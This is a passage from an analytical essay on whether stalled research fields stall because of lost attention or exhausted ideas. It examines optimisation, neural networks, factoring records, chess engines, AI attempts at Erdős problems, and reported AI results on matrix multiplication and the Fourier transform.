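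After the burst faded, the standard methods barely improved between 2004 and 2012, and many practitioners considered linear programming a solved problem. But the number of authors writing about it kept rising, so exhausted ideas explain this second stall better than lost attention, unless most of the new authors were only using the methods.

Integer programming comes closer to isolating the effect of research attention. Researchers steadily published useful theory from the mid-1960s to the late 1990s, but commercial software kept using essentially the methods of the 1970s. Some researchers modified this software to demonstrate their ideas on real problems, but the companies still didn't adopt the ideas.

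In 1998 the CPLEX team set out to add as many of these unused ideas as it could. The resulting version was more than ten times as fast as the one before. Bixby tested twelve versions on 1,892 real problems and estimated that the software had become about 29,000 times as fast by 2007, not counting gains from faster machines.

Theorists had kept working on integer programming throughout, so the field would have looked healthy by a count of papers, but little effort had gone into turning those papers into programs. The timing of the later progress may still not have been accidental. Cutting planes, one group of unused ideas, add constraints that rule out fractional answers, and the program must then solve the linear problem again. This took much less computation once linear programming had improved, so the same ideas might have helped less in 1985.

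### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, had only one layer that could learn. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks could not do some simple tasks. Deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, requires another layer.

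Like the lower bound for comparison sorting, this limit applied to one type of method, but researchers and funders turned mostly to programs that followed hand-written rules. A few groups continued, including those of Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland.

The field needed a way to train several layers. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. Paul Werbos described the idea in his 1974 thesis, but it attracted little notice until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986. A useful method had gone largely unused for twelve years, which fits well with the explanation that fields stall because they lose research attention.

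A second lull began in the 1990s. Support vector machines, a rival method with a tidier theory, worked at least as well on many of the small data sets then available. Neural networks again became a minority interest, although the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began supporting a small programme led by Hinton in 2004.

Researchers came back in large numbers after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network now called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Attendance at the field's main conference rose from under 2,000 in 2012 to about 13,000 in 2019.

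AlexNet combined old ideas with new resources. Backpropagation was decades old, and Yann LeCun had used it to train similar networks in 1989. But AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled images and trained for five or six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A good mid-1990s workstation, at perhaps 100 million operations a second, would have needed about 150 years. More researchers in 1995 could not have solved this problem, though a supercomputer a thousand times as fast would have needed only two months.

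A 2010 experiment helps to separate the effect of faster hardware from that of larger data sets. Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained plain networks with ordinary backpropagation to recognise handwritten digits from a 1990s collection. With GPUs, many more units and distorted copies of the original images, they reached an error rate of 0.35%, the best result at the time. For this small task, faster hardware could revive an old method without a new collection of data. Recognising a thousand kinds of object probably needed the larger data set.

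The effect of renewed attention is easier to see after 2012. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. They compared this with the elevenfold fall in cost expected from hardware improving at its traditional rate. The target and the data were the same, so the 44-fold gain came from better methods.

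But OpenAI also estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs rose about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Much of that rise came from people spending more money because networks had started to work, so it reflected increased attention as well as faster chips.

Lost attention therefore explains the first lull better than the second. In the 1990s, researchers already had many of the main ideas but could not yet use them at the necessary scale.

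### Integer factoring

Factoring a large number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA encryption is secure only if this is hard, so researchers have always had a reason to look for faster methods. In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of challenge numbers to encourage research.

The number field sieve, the best general method for factoring large numbers, matured in the early 1990s. It soon outperformed the older quadratic sieve. According to *Information and Computation*, factoring the 130-digit RSA-130 with it took almost ten times less computation than the quadratic sieve had needed for the slightly smaller RSA-129. Nobody has since published a general method for ordinary computers whose running time grows more slowly as the numbers get larger.

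Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the largest factored number had nevertheless grown by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold. She couldn't tell how much of the growth in digits came from hardware.

The sieve's running time gives a rough answer. For a number N, it grows approximately like

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

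If we ignore the formula's smaller terms, factoring a 232-digit number should take about 700,000 times as much computation as factoring a 120-digit one. Faster computing accounts for a factor of 10,000, which leaves a factor of about 70 for better programs and larger budgets. The same formula also shows how the records slowed after 2009.

| Date of record | Digits | People named | Expected cost (2005 record = 1) |
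|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | 200 | 4 | 1 |
| December 2009 | 232 | 13 | 28 |
| December 2019 | 240 | 6 | 63 |
| February 2020 | 250 | The same 6 | 170 |
| September 2026 | 260 | Lu | 440 |
| September 2026 | 270 | Weis, with Claude | 1,100 |

The difficulty of the record rose 28-fold in under five years and then only about 40-fold in the next 17. If hardware had doubled in efficiency every two years after 2009, the same budget would have bought about 300 times as much computation by 2026. The records therefore advanced much less than hardware alone should have allowed, which suggests people were putting less into them.

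Few teams were active. *Integer Factoring Records* lists the same six people for the 2019 and 2020 records, and three of them had also worked on the 2009 record. Thomé (2024) noted in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography* that the 2020 records still stood.

RSA Laboratories ended its challenge in 2007, so the 2009 team was too late to win a $50,000 prize, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. But the prizes were probably never the main motive. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that factoring the 250-digit number took about 2,700 core-years. Even at one US cent per core-hour, that would cost about $240,000.

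Better methods were partly responsible for the later records. The 2019 team said that, because of new variants and well-chosen parameters, its computations took much less work than expected. For a related problem, discrete logarithms, it estimated a threefold reduction in computation on identical hardware. That gain is useful but far smaller than the gains in linear programming. *Smooth Subsum Search* (2023) attributes new factoring records mostly to better implementations and faster machines.

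The two records of 2026 came within about two weeks of each other. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit number. Hall reported in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, expected this to take only about three times as much work as the team's 250-digit number. Stephen Weis then factored a 270-digit number with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, as he notes in *RSA-896* (2026).

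*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs, and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running the whole time. Both records still used the number field sieve. They show that the pause after 2020 came from a lack of computing and effort, but not that there was a better algorithm to be found.

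Two hobbyists also returned to the older quadratic sieve after specialists had moved on to a better method. According to *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), the sieve's record stood at 135 digits from 2002 until 2020, when P. Konsor factored a 140-digit number in about 6,000 core-hours. B. Buhrow later cut that time to 1,791 core-hours and reached 150 digits in 2025. Some of the saving may come from faster processors, but the hobbyists still found that the old method had room to improve.

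Researchers also made progress on a more theoretical part of factoring. The fastest practical methods rely on random choices or unproved assumptions. For methods that use neither, the best guaranteed running time had been stalled at about N^(1/4) since the 1970s. Around 2020, Markus Hittmeir reduced the exponent to 2/9 and David Harvey reduced it to 1/5. Even the new bound is about 10⁵⁰ steps for a 250-digit number, far more than any computer can perform.

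Exhaustion is the better explanation for the lack of a successor to the sieve, because codebreakers and cryptographers had strong reasons to look for one. But a government agency that found a faster method might keep it secret, so the lack of a published successor is weaker evidence than it seems. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had major unpublished results relevant to codebreaking. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026), this grew into a rumour about factoring. If the rumour is true, the ideas had not run out.

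### Computer chess

According to Grace, chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and faster hardware accounted for roughly half of that. Stockfish's developers were able to run far more tests from 2013, when Gary Linscott set up Fishtest on computers lent by volunteers. For each proposed change, the altered program plays thousands of games against the existing one, and developers keep the change if the altered program does better. Stockfish gained roughly 120 points in Fishtest's first year.

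This is good evidence that more effort speeds up progress even in a mature subject. But some of the extra progress came from Fishtest making each developer's work more effective, because it could detect improvements worth only a point or two that a smaller test would miss.

The jump in 2020 came instead from a new way of scoring positions. Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves and scores each resulting position. Experts had written the scoring rules by hand and refined them with Fishtest. In 2018 Yu Nasu introduced a small neural network for scoring positions in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of the position, so the program can update part of the network instead of recalculating everything.

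Shogi programmers had already combined this network with a search based on Stockfish's, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, which made it easier to bring the idea back to chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network was added to the main program on 6 August 2020. It gained about 93 rating points over the handwritten rules in 60,000 quick games, and about 89 in 40,000 games with more computing power. It did so even though, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, it roughly halved the speed of the search.

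Erdil and colleagues equate each halving of computing time with 99 points, so the 93-point gain was equivalent to almost doubling efficiency, or about a year and a half of progress at Stockfish's average rate. Both versions played on the same kind of processor, so faster hardware can't explain the difference, although training the network took extra computation.

An increase in volunteers probably doesn't explain the sudden jump either because, as Grace points out, the number of people working on a problem usually changes little over short periods. The jump came from an idea in a neighbouring field, much as outsiders brought new approaches to the medical subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied. Developers could have spent years refining the old rules without finding this idea, even though nothing about chess ruled it out.

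The new idea attracted further work. Linscott and Tomasz Sobczyk began building a tool to train high-quality networks on a GPU in a couple of hours, according to the Stockfish team's notes on version 14. Nasu also suggested three more techniques from shogi that he thought might add another 100 to 200 points. An analyst looking only at yearly totals could easily mistake some of this progress for the result of extra testing, and Stockfish's fitted r of 0.83 could reflect the same mistake.

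### Why people came back

In most of these cases, researchers returned because something had made the field more promising. Karmarkar's method drew them back to linear programming, and backpropagation and later GPUs drew them back to neural networks. GPUs and AI assistance made new factoring records practical. The progress that followed therefore reflects both the extra effort and the advances that attracted it.

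The Jones law shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a new technique doubles a field's growth rate with the same staff. The news then attracts enough newcomers to quadruple the number of researchers, which doubles the growth rate again, to four times what it was. An analyst who ignores the technique will see four times the researchers producing four times the growth and conclude that λ is 1. Quadrupling the number of researchers in another stalled field, without a new technique, would only double its growth rate.

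Improvements that didn't use the new idea help show the effect of attention. Simplex is the best example, since people attracted by Karmarkar's work improved it even though his method was different. Similarly, the developers of the 1998 version of CPLEX used ideas that were already in print. In both cases, attention seems to have produced large gains, though better computers and software make the exact amount uncertain.

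Failed attempts to revive a stalled field often go unpublished, so the successful ones make lost attention look like a more common cause of stalls than it is. Historians remember linear programming and neural networks partly because the people who returned to them succeeded. Grace similarly warns that the algorithms people write about may be the ones that improved unusually fast.

A fairer test would assign researchers to a large set of stalled problems, without picking the promising ones, and record every failure. Few human researchers would agree to spend years this way, but AI systems can attempt hundreds of problems at a modest cost each.

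## What happened when AI systems worked through neglected problems?

The closest thing to this fairer test involves the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed them in print and in letters, and offered cash prizes for some. Since late 2025, AI systems have attempted hundreds of the unsolved ones, and some of the people running these systems have reported the failures as well as the successes.

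The attempts became practical because Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős problems on a website in 2023. By September 2026 it listed 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Some have become central to subfields, while many never attracted much attention. In a blog post quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom said he hoped that modern techniques would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult, interesting ones. That would largely separate the problems that were open because of neglect from those that were open because they were hard.

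The Erdős problems are mathematical problems, mostly in number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement) and graph theory (the study of networks). Algorithm designers draw heavily on the last two fields. An open algorithmic problem can be just as obscure, and an expert can check a proposed answer to either kind of problem.

But a proof or a counterexample settles a conjecture for good, while an algorithm can be improved many times. The Erdős problems therefore can't show whether each improvement makes the next one harder, which is what β measures. Each Erdős problem also has an answer to find, unless the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it. An algorithm family may have no improvements left to find, as Liu concluded for most of the MIT families.

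### Solutions already in print

Some of the problems thought to be open had been solved long ago. In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of them, and it cited a published solution, according to Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then searched for more. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that they found published solutions to 10 problems and partial progress on another 10. It adds that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems somebody had already solved.

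Feng, Trinh and colleagues explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) that labelling an Erdős problem "open" meant only that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and not found one. They give several examples of solutions such a search can miss. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. A 1981 paper answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question.

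Even Erdős's own solutions were overlooked. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced on Bloom's site that an AI model had solved problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper.

Between October 2025 and early 2026, AI tools helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old results, according to Scientific American. The problems settled by old results needed no new ideas. Lost attention explains why they were still listed as open, but it was attention to the literature that had lapsed, since someone had already done the research.

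A similar search might find forgotten algorithms, though probably fewer in the MIT data, because specialists have read the literature on sorting or shortest paths much more closely than work on a minor question about sets of integers.

### Seven hundred problems in a week

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia is built on the company's Gemini model and includes a checker that rejects answers it classifies as wrong. Mathematicians graded the answers that passed.

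| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| Answers with no earlier solution in print, as far as the team could tell | 5 |
| Of those, answers that settled the whole problem | 2 |

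Fifty of the 63 correct answers had no mathematical value because they relied on a flawed or misread version of the problem. The mathematicians spent longer searching for earlier solutions than checking the proofs. At one point nine solutions seemed new to them, but the number fell to five as they learned more. Problem 397 was a variant of a question set in 2012 to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

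Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty". In their experts' view, none of the five new solutions would make a research paper on its own, and some were at the level of a graduate exercise. Problem 652 followed immediately from published results. The team thought it quite likely that people had found all of these solutions years ago and not bothered to publish them.

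This is convincing for the 13 problems, but provides no evidence about the other 687. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, since it mixes new solutions with old ones and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Aletheia found new solutions to 5 of the 700, or 0.7%. It may have solved a few more, because the mathematicians did not grade the 488 answers that its checker rejected.

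Other AI systems solved problems that Aletheia had missed. In early January 2026, Barreto and his friend Liam Price used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to find an argument for Erdős problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, turned the argument into a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the result as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own, with no earlier solution found.

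The result was a first, but a modest one. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes the problem as minor. By the end of January, Feng and colleagues counted eight problems that AI systems had fully solved without human help, only two of them from the Aletheia run.

Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician, and Mehmet Mars Seven set up *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public log of AI attempts at open problems, most of them made with GPT-5.2 Pro. Success was also rare there, at 1 to 2% on Erdős problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

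### Proofs that a computer can check

Because expert checking took so long, another Google DeepMind team had its system write proofs directly in Lean. The agent drafts a proof, sends it to Lean and uses any error messages to revise it (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). A proof that passes is correct, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question Erdős asked.

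The team ran its best agent on all 353 open Erdős statements that volunteers and researchers had translated into Lean by then. The agent proved or disproved nine of them (2.5%). Two are parts of problem 12, from 1970, which asks how dense an infinite set of whole numbers can be if no member divides the sum of two larger ones. Researchers had already published several papers on this problem, so neglect alone doesn't explain why it stayed open for 56 years.

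The count of nine statements overstates the result a little. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine come from seven problems, because the collection includes parts and variants, and that the agent unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. That is cheap, but in an unselective search the cost of each success also includes the failed attempts. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, every success would have cost about $12,000. The true figure may be higher, because when the agent couldn't solve a problem, it kept working until it reached a limit of 3,000 rounds.

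In a sample of the failures, the agent often left one step unproved, and that step restated the problem in slightly different words. In other cases it relied on supposedly published theorems that don't exist. These attempts seem to have lacked an idea rather than nearly worked. But The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the successes cluster in areas where Lean's library of known results is well developed. Some problems may have gone unsolved only because the agent would have had to build too much background first.

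The same agent did better on a more obscure collection. It proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which lists number patterns and their properties. This fits the attention explanation if fewer people had tried these conjectures. But the conjectures may also just be easier, and the agent failed to prove most of them.

Another of the agent's results concerns anchored gradient descent-ascent, an algorithm for problems in which some variables push a quantity down while others push it up, as in a two-player game. The agent proved that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, a faster rate than anyone had previously proved. It searched for the proof and a new schedule of step sizes at the same time. The approach can therefore work on algorithms too, although one success doesn't show how often.

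### The count so far

The number of solved problems on Bloom's site rose from 420 at the end of October 2025 to 565 in early August 2026, or about 16 a month. In the 20 months before September 2025, when AI played little part, 111 problems changed from open to solved, or between five and six a month. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's effect, since Bloom added 112 problems after October and some of them may already have been solved when he listed them. The number of open problems fell by only 33, from 685 to 652.

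Human attention was also growing. In August 2025 Bloom added a comments section, and a community of amateurs and professionals formed around it. Its members found some of the later solutions, with or without AI.

The mathematician Terence Tao kept a public wiki of AI contributions that separates these cases better. *From Solvers to Research* counted the wiki's entries up to 30 June 2026, after which the wiki stopped recording new ones.

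| Type of contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI mostly alone, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI mostly alone, comparable work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI mostly alone, building on comparable work | 37 |
| AI with significant human help | 116 |
| AI-assisted literature search | 77 |

A problem can appear in more than one row, and the entries include partial, unverified and incorrect solutions. If all 57 entries in the first row were complete and correct, they would account for about 8% of the 700 problems open in December.

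These figures are already old, and current models may solve problems that the models of January 2026 could not. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 groups of results from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems from across mathematics. That suggests a yield of about 9%, but this is a rough estimate because OpenAI selected and combined the results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes AI systems as having recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

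### Neglected, easy or both?

Tao attributes the early successes to the catalogue's long tail of little-studied problems. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he wrote that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and nobody had seriously studied many of the easier ones. An AI system that tries every problem will therefore solve the easy, forgotten ones first.

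Bloom's view is similar. He and Adamczewski write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for a few famous problems that many people had worked on, such as the unit distance conjecture.

Tao also warns that the public record is biased. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) he writes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies and users often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much people helped. The number of attempts matters because ten solutions from 20 attempts would mean that neglected problems are usually easy, while ten from 1,000 would mean that they rarely are. Results from the Aletheia run, the public log and the Lean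 run include the failures, and all three had yields of less than 3% on Erdős problems.

Another difficulty is that people mostly judged the solved problems to have been neglected after they were solved. A short proof makes it look as though nobody tried very hard, even if several people did and missed it. A better test would count the papers on each problem before an AI run, then compare the share solved among problems with few papers and among those with many. If neglect kept problems open, the share should be higher for those with few papers.

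Even without this count, the Aletheia results limit how easy neglected problems can have been for that system. If only 100 of the 700 problems were neglected, and all 13 that Aletheia resolved were among them, it would still have failed on 87% of the neglected ones. If 500 were neglected, it would have failed on more than 97%.

So neglected problems aren't necessarily easy, but a failed run doesn't show that a problem is hard. None of the seven problems that the Lean run solved was among the 13 that Aletheia had resolved. Results also depended on the prompt. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was. One attempt by one model is a small amount of research effort, and the problems it left unsolved may need more effort, a better system or a new idea.

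Many of the solutions came from people without much training, so the problems evidently hadn't stayed open for lack of a rare human talent. This gives some support to the attention explanation. Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, hobbyists and undergraduates using public models produced most of the new results, despite the interest from large AI companies. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets.

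But the models contributed more than extra hours. They were trained on results from many specialties, so they can supply a technique that the few people interested in a problem didn't know or hadn't thought to use. Problem 1196, about sets of integers in which no member divides another, may be an example. According to Nature, people who had tried it began by restating it in terms of probability, but GPT solved it in its original form. The mathematician Daniel Litt called this result "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. As with the outsiders who entered medical subfields after a star scientist died, a different approach seems to have mattered more here than a larger number of people.

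The successes have also led some experts to stop working on Erdős problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because there is no longer any point. Meanwhile, Tao reports that Bloom's site has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct, and that for a substantial number, no expert has yet volunteered to check the argument.

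## Did problems that kept experts' attention also give way to AI?

The obscure Erdős problems show that neglected problems can give way once someone looks at them. They are less useful for testing whether problems stall because their ideas are exhausted. That test requires a problem that experts kept working on even as their gains shrank. If its ideas were exhausted, further effort should gain little.

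Matrix multiplication suits this test unusually well because experts worked on it for more than fifty years, measured their progress by a single number, and have known the best possible value of that number since November 2026.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the same method works on the blocks, and on the blocks within them. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven, so the work grows as n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

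By 1987 researchers had lowered the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, to about 2.376. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". One of them, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, lowered the record from 2.37287 to 2.37286.

Nearly all of these records came from refining one technique, the laser method. Researchers had even proved limits on how far it could go. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the standard version couldn't get below 2.3725, and broad generalisations couldn't get below about 2.3078. Less symmetrical versions passed the first limit, but only by about 0.001.

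In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by an unreleased AI model that ω is at most 2.25. The best earlier bound was 2.371177, so the proof lowered the bound by about 25 times as much as the previous 39 years of work had. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the improvements from those 39 years saved about 4% of the steps, and the new method cuts the remaining steps to about a third.

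The new method starts from polynomials, which are much cheaper to multiply than matrices. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a simplified version. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P₍c+1₎. Instead of doing c + 1 multiplications, we form c combinations, Eⱼ = Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, where z is the polynomials' variable. We multiply A by each combination and add the results, shifting each one by one more power of z than the last:

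AE₁ + zAE₂ + … + z^(c−1)AE_c = AP₁ − z^c AP₍c+1₎

Everything in between cancels, leaving two products. If c is large enough, they occupy separate ranges of powers of z, so we can read off AP₁ and then work out the others one by one. That gives c + 1 products for c multiplications, but the combinations are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which offsets the saving.

But there is a gap of unused powers between the two surviving products. OpenAI's model had found a way to fit part of one more product into such a gap, and Pass generalised it so that c multiplications give c + 2 results. Repeating this in many variables and translating the result back into matrices gives any exponent above

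(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, already below the old record. As c grows, the two logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

None of this is useful in practice yet. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its hidden constants are enormous. But its main steps are fairly simple algebra, and people who had worked on the problem for decades had missed them.

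*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) soon proved that the ingredients of the new method can't get below 9/4. Researchers had proved similar limits for the laser method, so this result alone didn't show that the problem was finished. On 24 November, however, OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and the constant doesn't affect the exponent.

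Most experts had expected a different answer, ω = 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of it. He had thought that proving any lower bound above 2 might be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

The shrinking gains therefore reflected the limit of the known methods, not of the problem. About a sixth of the possible improvement, from 3 down to 2.25, remained to be found in 2026. An analyst who fitted the Jones law to the records before October would have found a very high β and predicted that more effort would achieve almost nothing.

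The matrix multiplication exponent can't be improved any further. A better algorithm closed about a third of the old gap between 2.371 and 2, and a better lower bound closed the rest. Nobody could have predicted that split from the record of past improvements. The old gap also falls within Liu's "small gap" category, so other families in that category may have more room for improvement than the label suggests. Further progress on matrix multiplication has to come from smaller constants, which matter most to anyone who wants to use the algorithm.

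### Limits that nobody had proved

The search for faster ways to compute the Fourier transform looked even more finished. The transform converts n samples of a signal into the strengths of the signal's frequencies. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes O(n log n) steps and runs in devices from mobile phones to MRI scanners. Cook (2026) writes in *Faster Fourier Transform* that this running time had seemed to be the best anyone could achieve.

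Unlike sorting, the Fourier transform had no proof of that kind. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the earlier lower bounds all restricted the algorithm in some way. For instance, Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 bound applies only to algorithms that never multiply by a number larger than one.

OpenAI's October release included an algorithm that takes n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, with ε = 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, that is fewer steps than n log n by about three parts in ten trillion. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he didn't expect anyone to use the algorithm soon. It mattered because it showed that n log n was not the limit.

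Seven weeks later, OpenAI published a much faster method and a matching lower bound. The method's step count and the lower bound are both within a factor of n√(log n) that is smaller than any fixed power of log n. Each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Even for a million samples, √(log n) is only about 4.5, so Maier puts the largest possible saving at a factor of four to five, ignoring constant factors.

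The FFT's growth rate had stood for 61 years while engineers and mathematicians used and studied it. Many of them probably never looked for a faster algorithm because they believed that none existed. If so, the search for one had lost attention even though many people worked in the field. The same explanation doesn't work for matrix multiplication, because anyone who believed that ω was 2 had good reason to keep looking for faster algorithms.

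In October, OpenAI's models produced a proof that another presumed limit, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis was that solving SAT-type logical formulas takes exponential time in the worst case. The 2015 proofs of the O(n²) limit for edit distance assumed a stronger form of the hypothesis, so they no longer establish that limit. Other arguments for the limit start from weaker assumptions and may still hold.

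Some presumed limits held. OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson says this implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard technique gives. Unless P = NP, researchers can stop looking for efficient algorithms that do better on those problems. A conjectured limit is therefore weak evidence that a field is exhausted, even when most experts believe it.

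### How often did well-studied problems yield?

Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform are striking successes, but we would not be writing about them if the model had failed. To judge how common such successes are, we also need to know about the failures.

The first famous Erdős problem that AI resolved was the unit distance conjecture, which it disproved in May 2026. The conjecture is about the largest number of pairs, among n points on a flat surface, that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, and for decades the best known arrangements hardly improved on a square grid. OpenAI reported that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

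According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a simple query to a chatbot succeeded after 80 years of human effort. Adamczewski and Bloom name two more Erdős problems that AI solved, numbers 146 and 183, which had also been the subject of many papers and partial results.

The October release is a much larger sample, with results on about 9% of some 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, so about 6% of the problems have full solutions. Another 27% of the results settle special cases.

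They also count 90 results on an AI-ranked list of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, or 18% of the list. If OpenAI's 4,000 problems included the whole list, the model made progress on only about 8% of the others. So fame, and the attention that goes with it, doesn't seem to have made problems more resistant to AI.

Selection probably explains some of this difference. OpenAI may have used more computing power on famous problems, and it has said its result on the Riemann zeta function did not come from its standard procedure. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems.

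FrontierMath Erdős tests AI models on a published list of 68 problems, which Bloom picked from those still open on his site because they seemed the most difficult and interesting. Most had received a great deal of attention for decades. In the first test, in September 2026, Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a fixed budget of $300 of computing and up to 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

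Epoch AI then let GPT-6 Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised its total from two solutions to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the first test. The extra attempts don't count towards the official score, which stayed at 3%.

The score understates how often AI solves such problems, for two reasons. First, Bloom chose from problems still unsolved after earlier AI successes, and he estimated that AI had already solved three to five of this calibre. Including those, the total would be 8 to 10 solved out of 71 to 73, or 11% to 14%. Second, the models had to write their proofs in Lean. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long in ordinary language, but its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, so a model could find such an argument and still fail the test because it couldn't write the proof in Lean.

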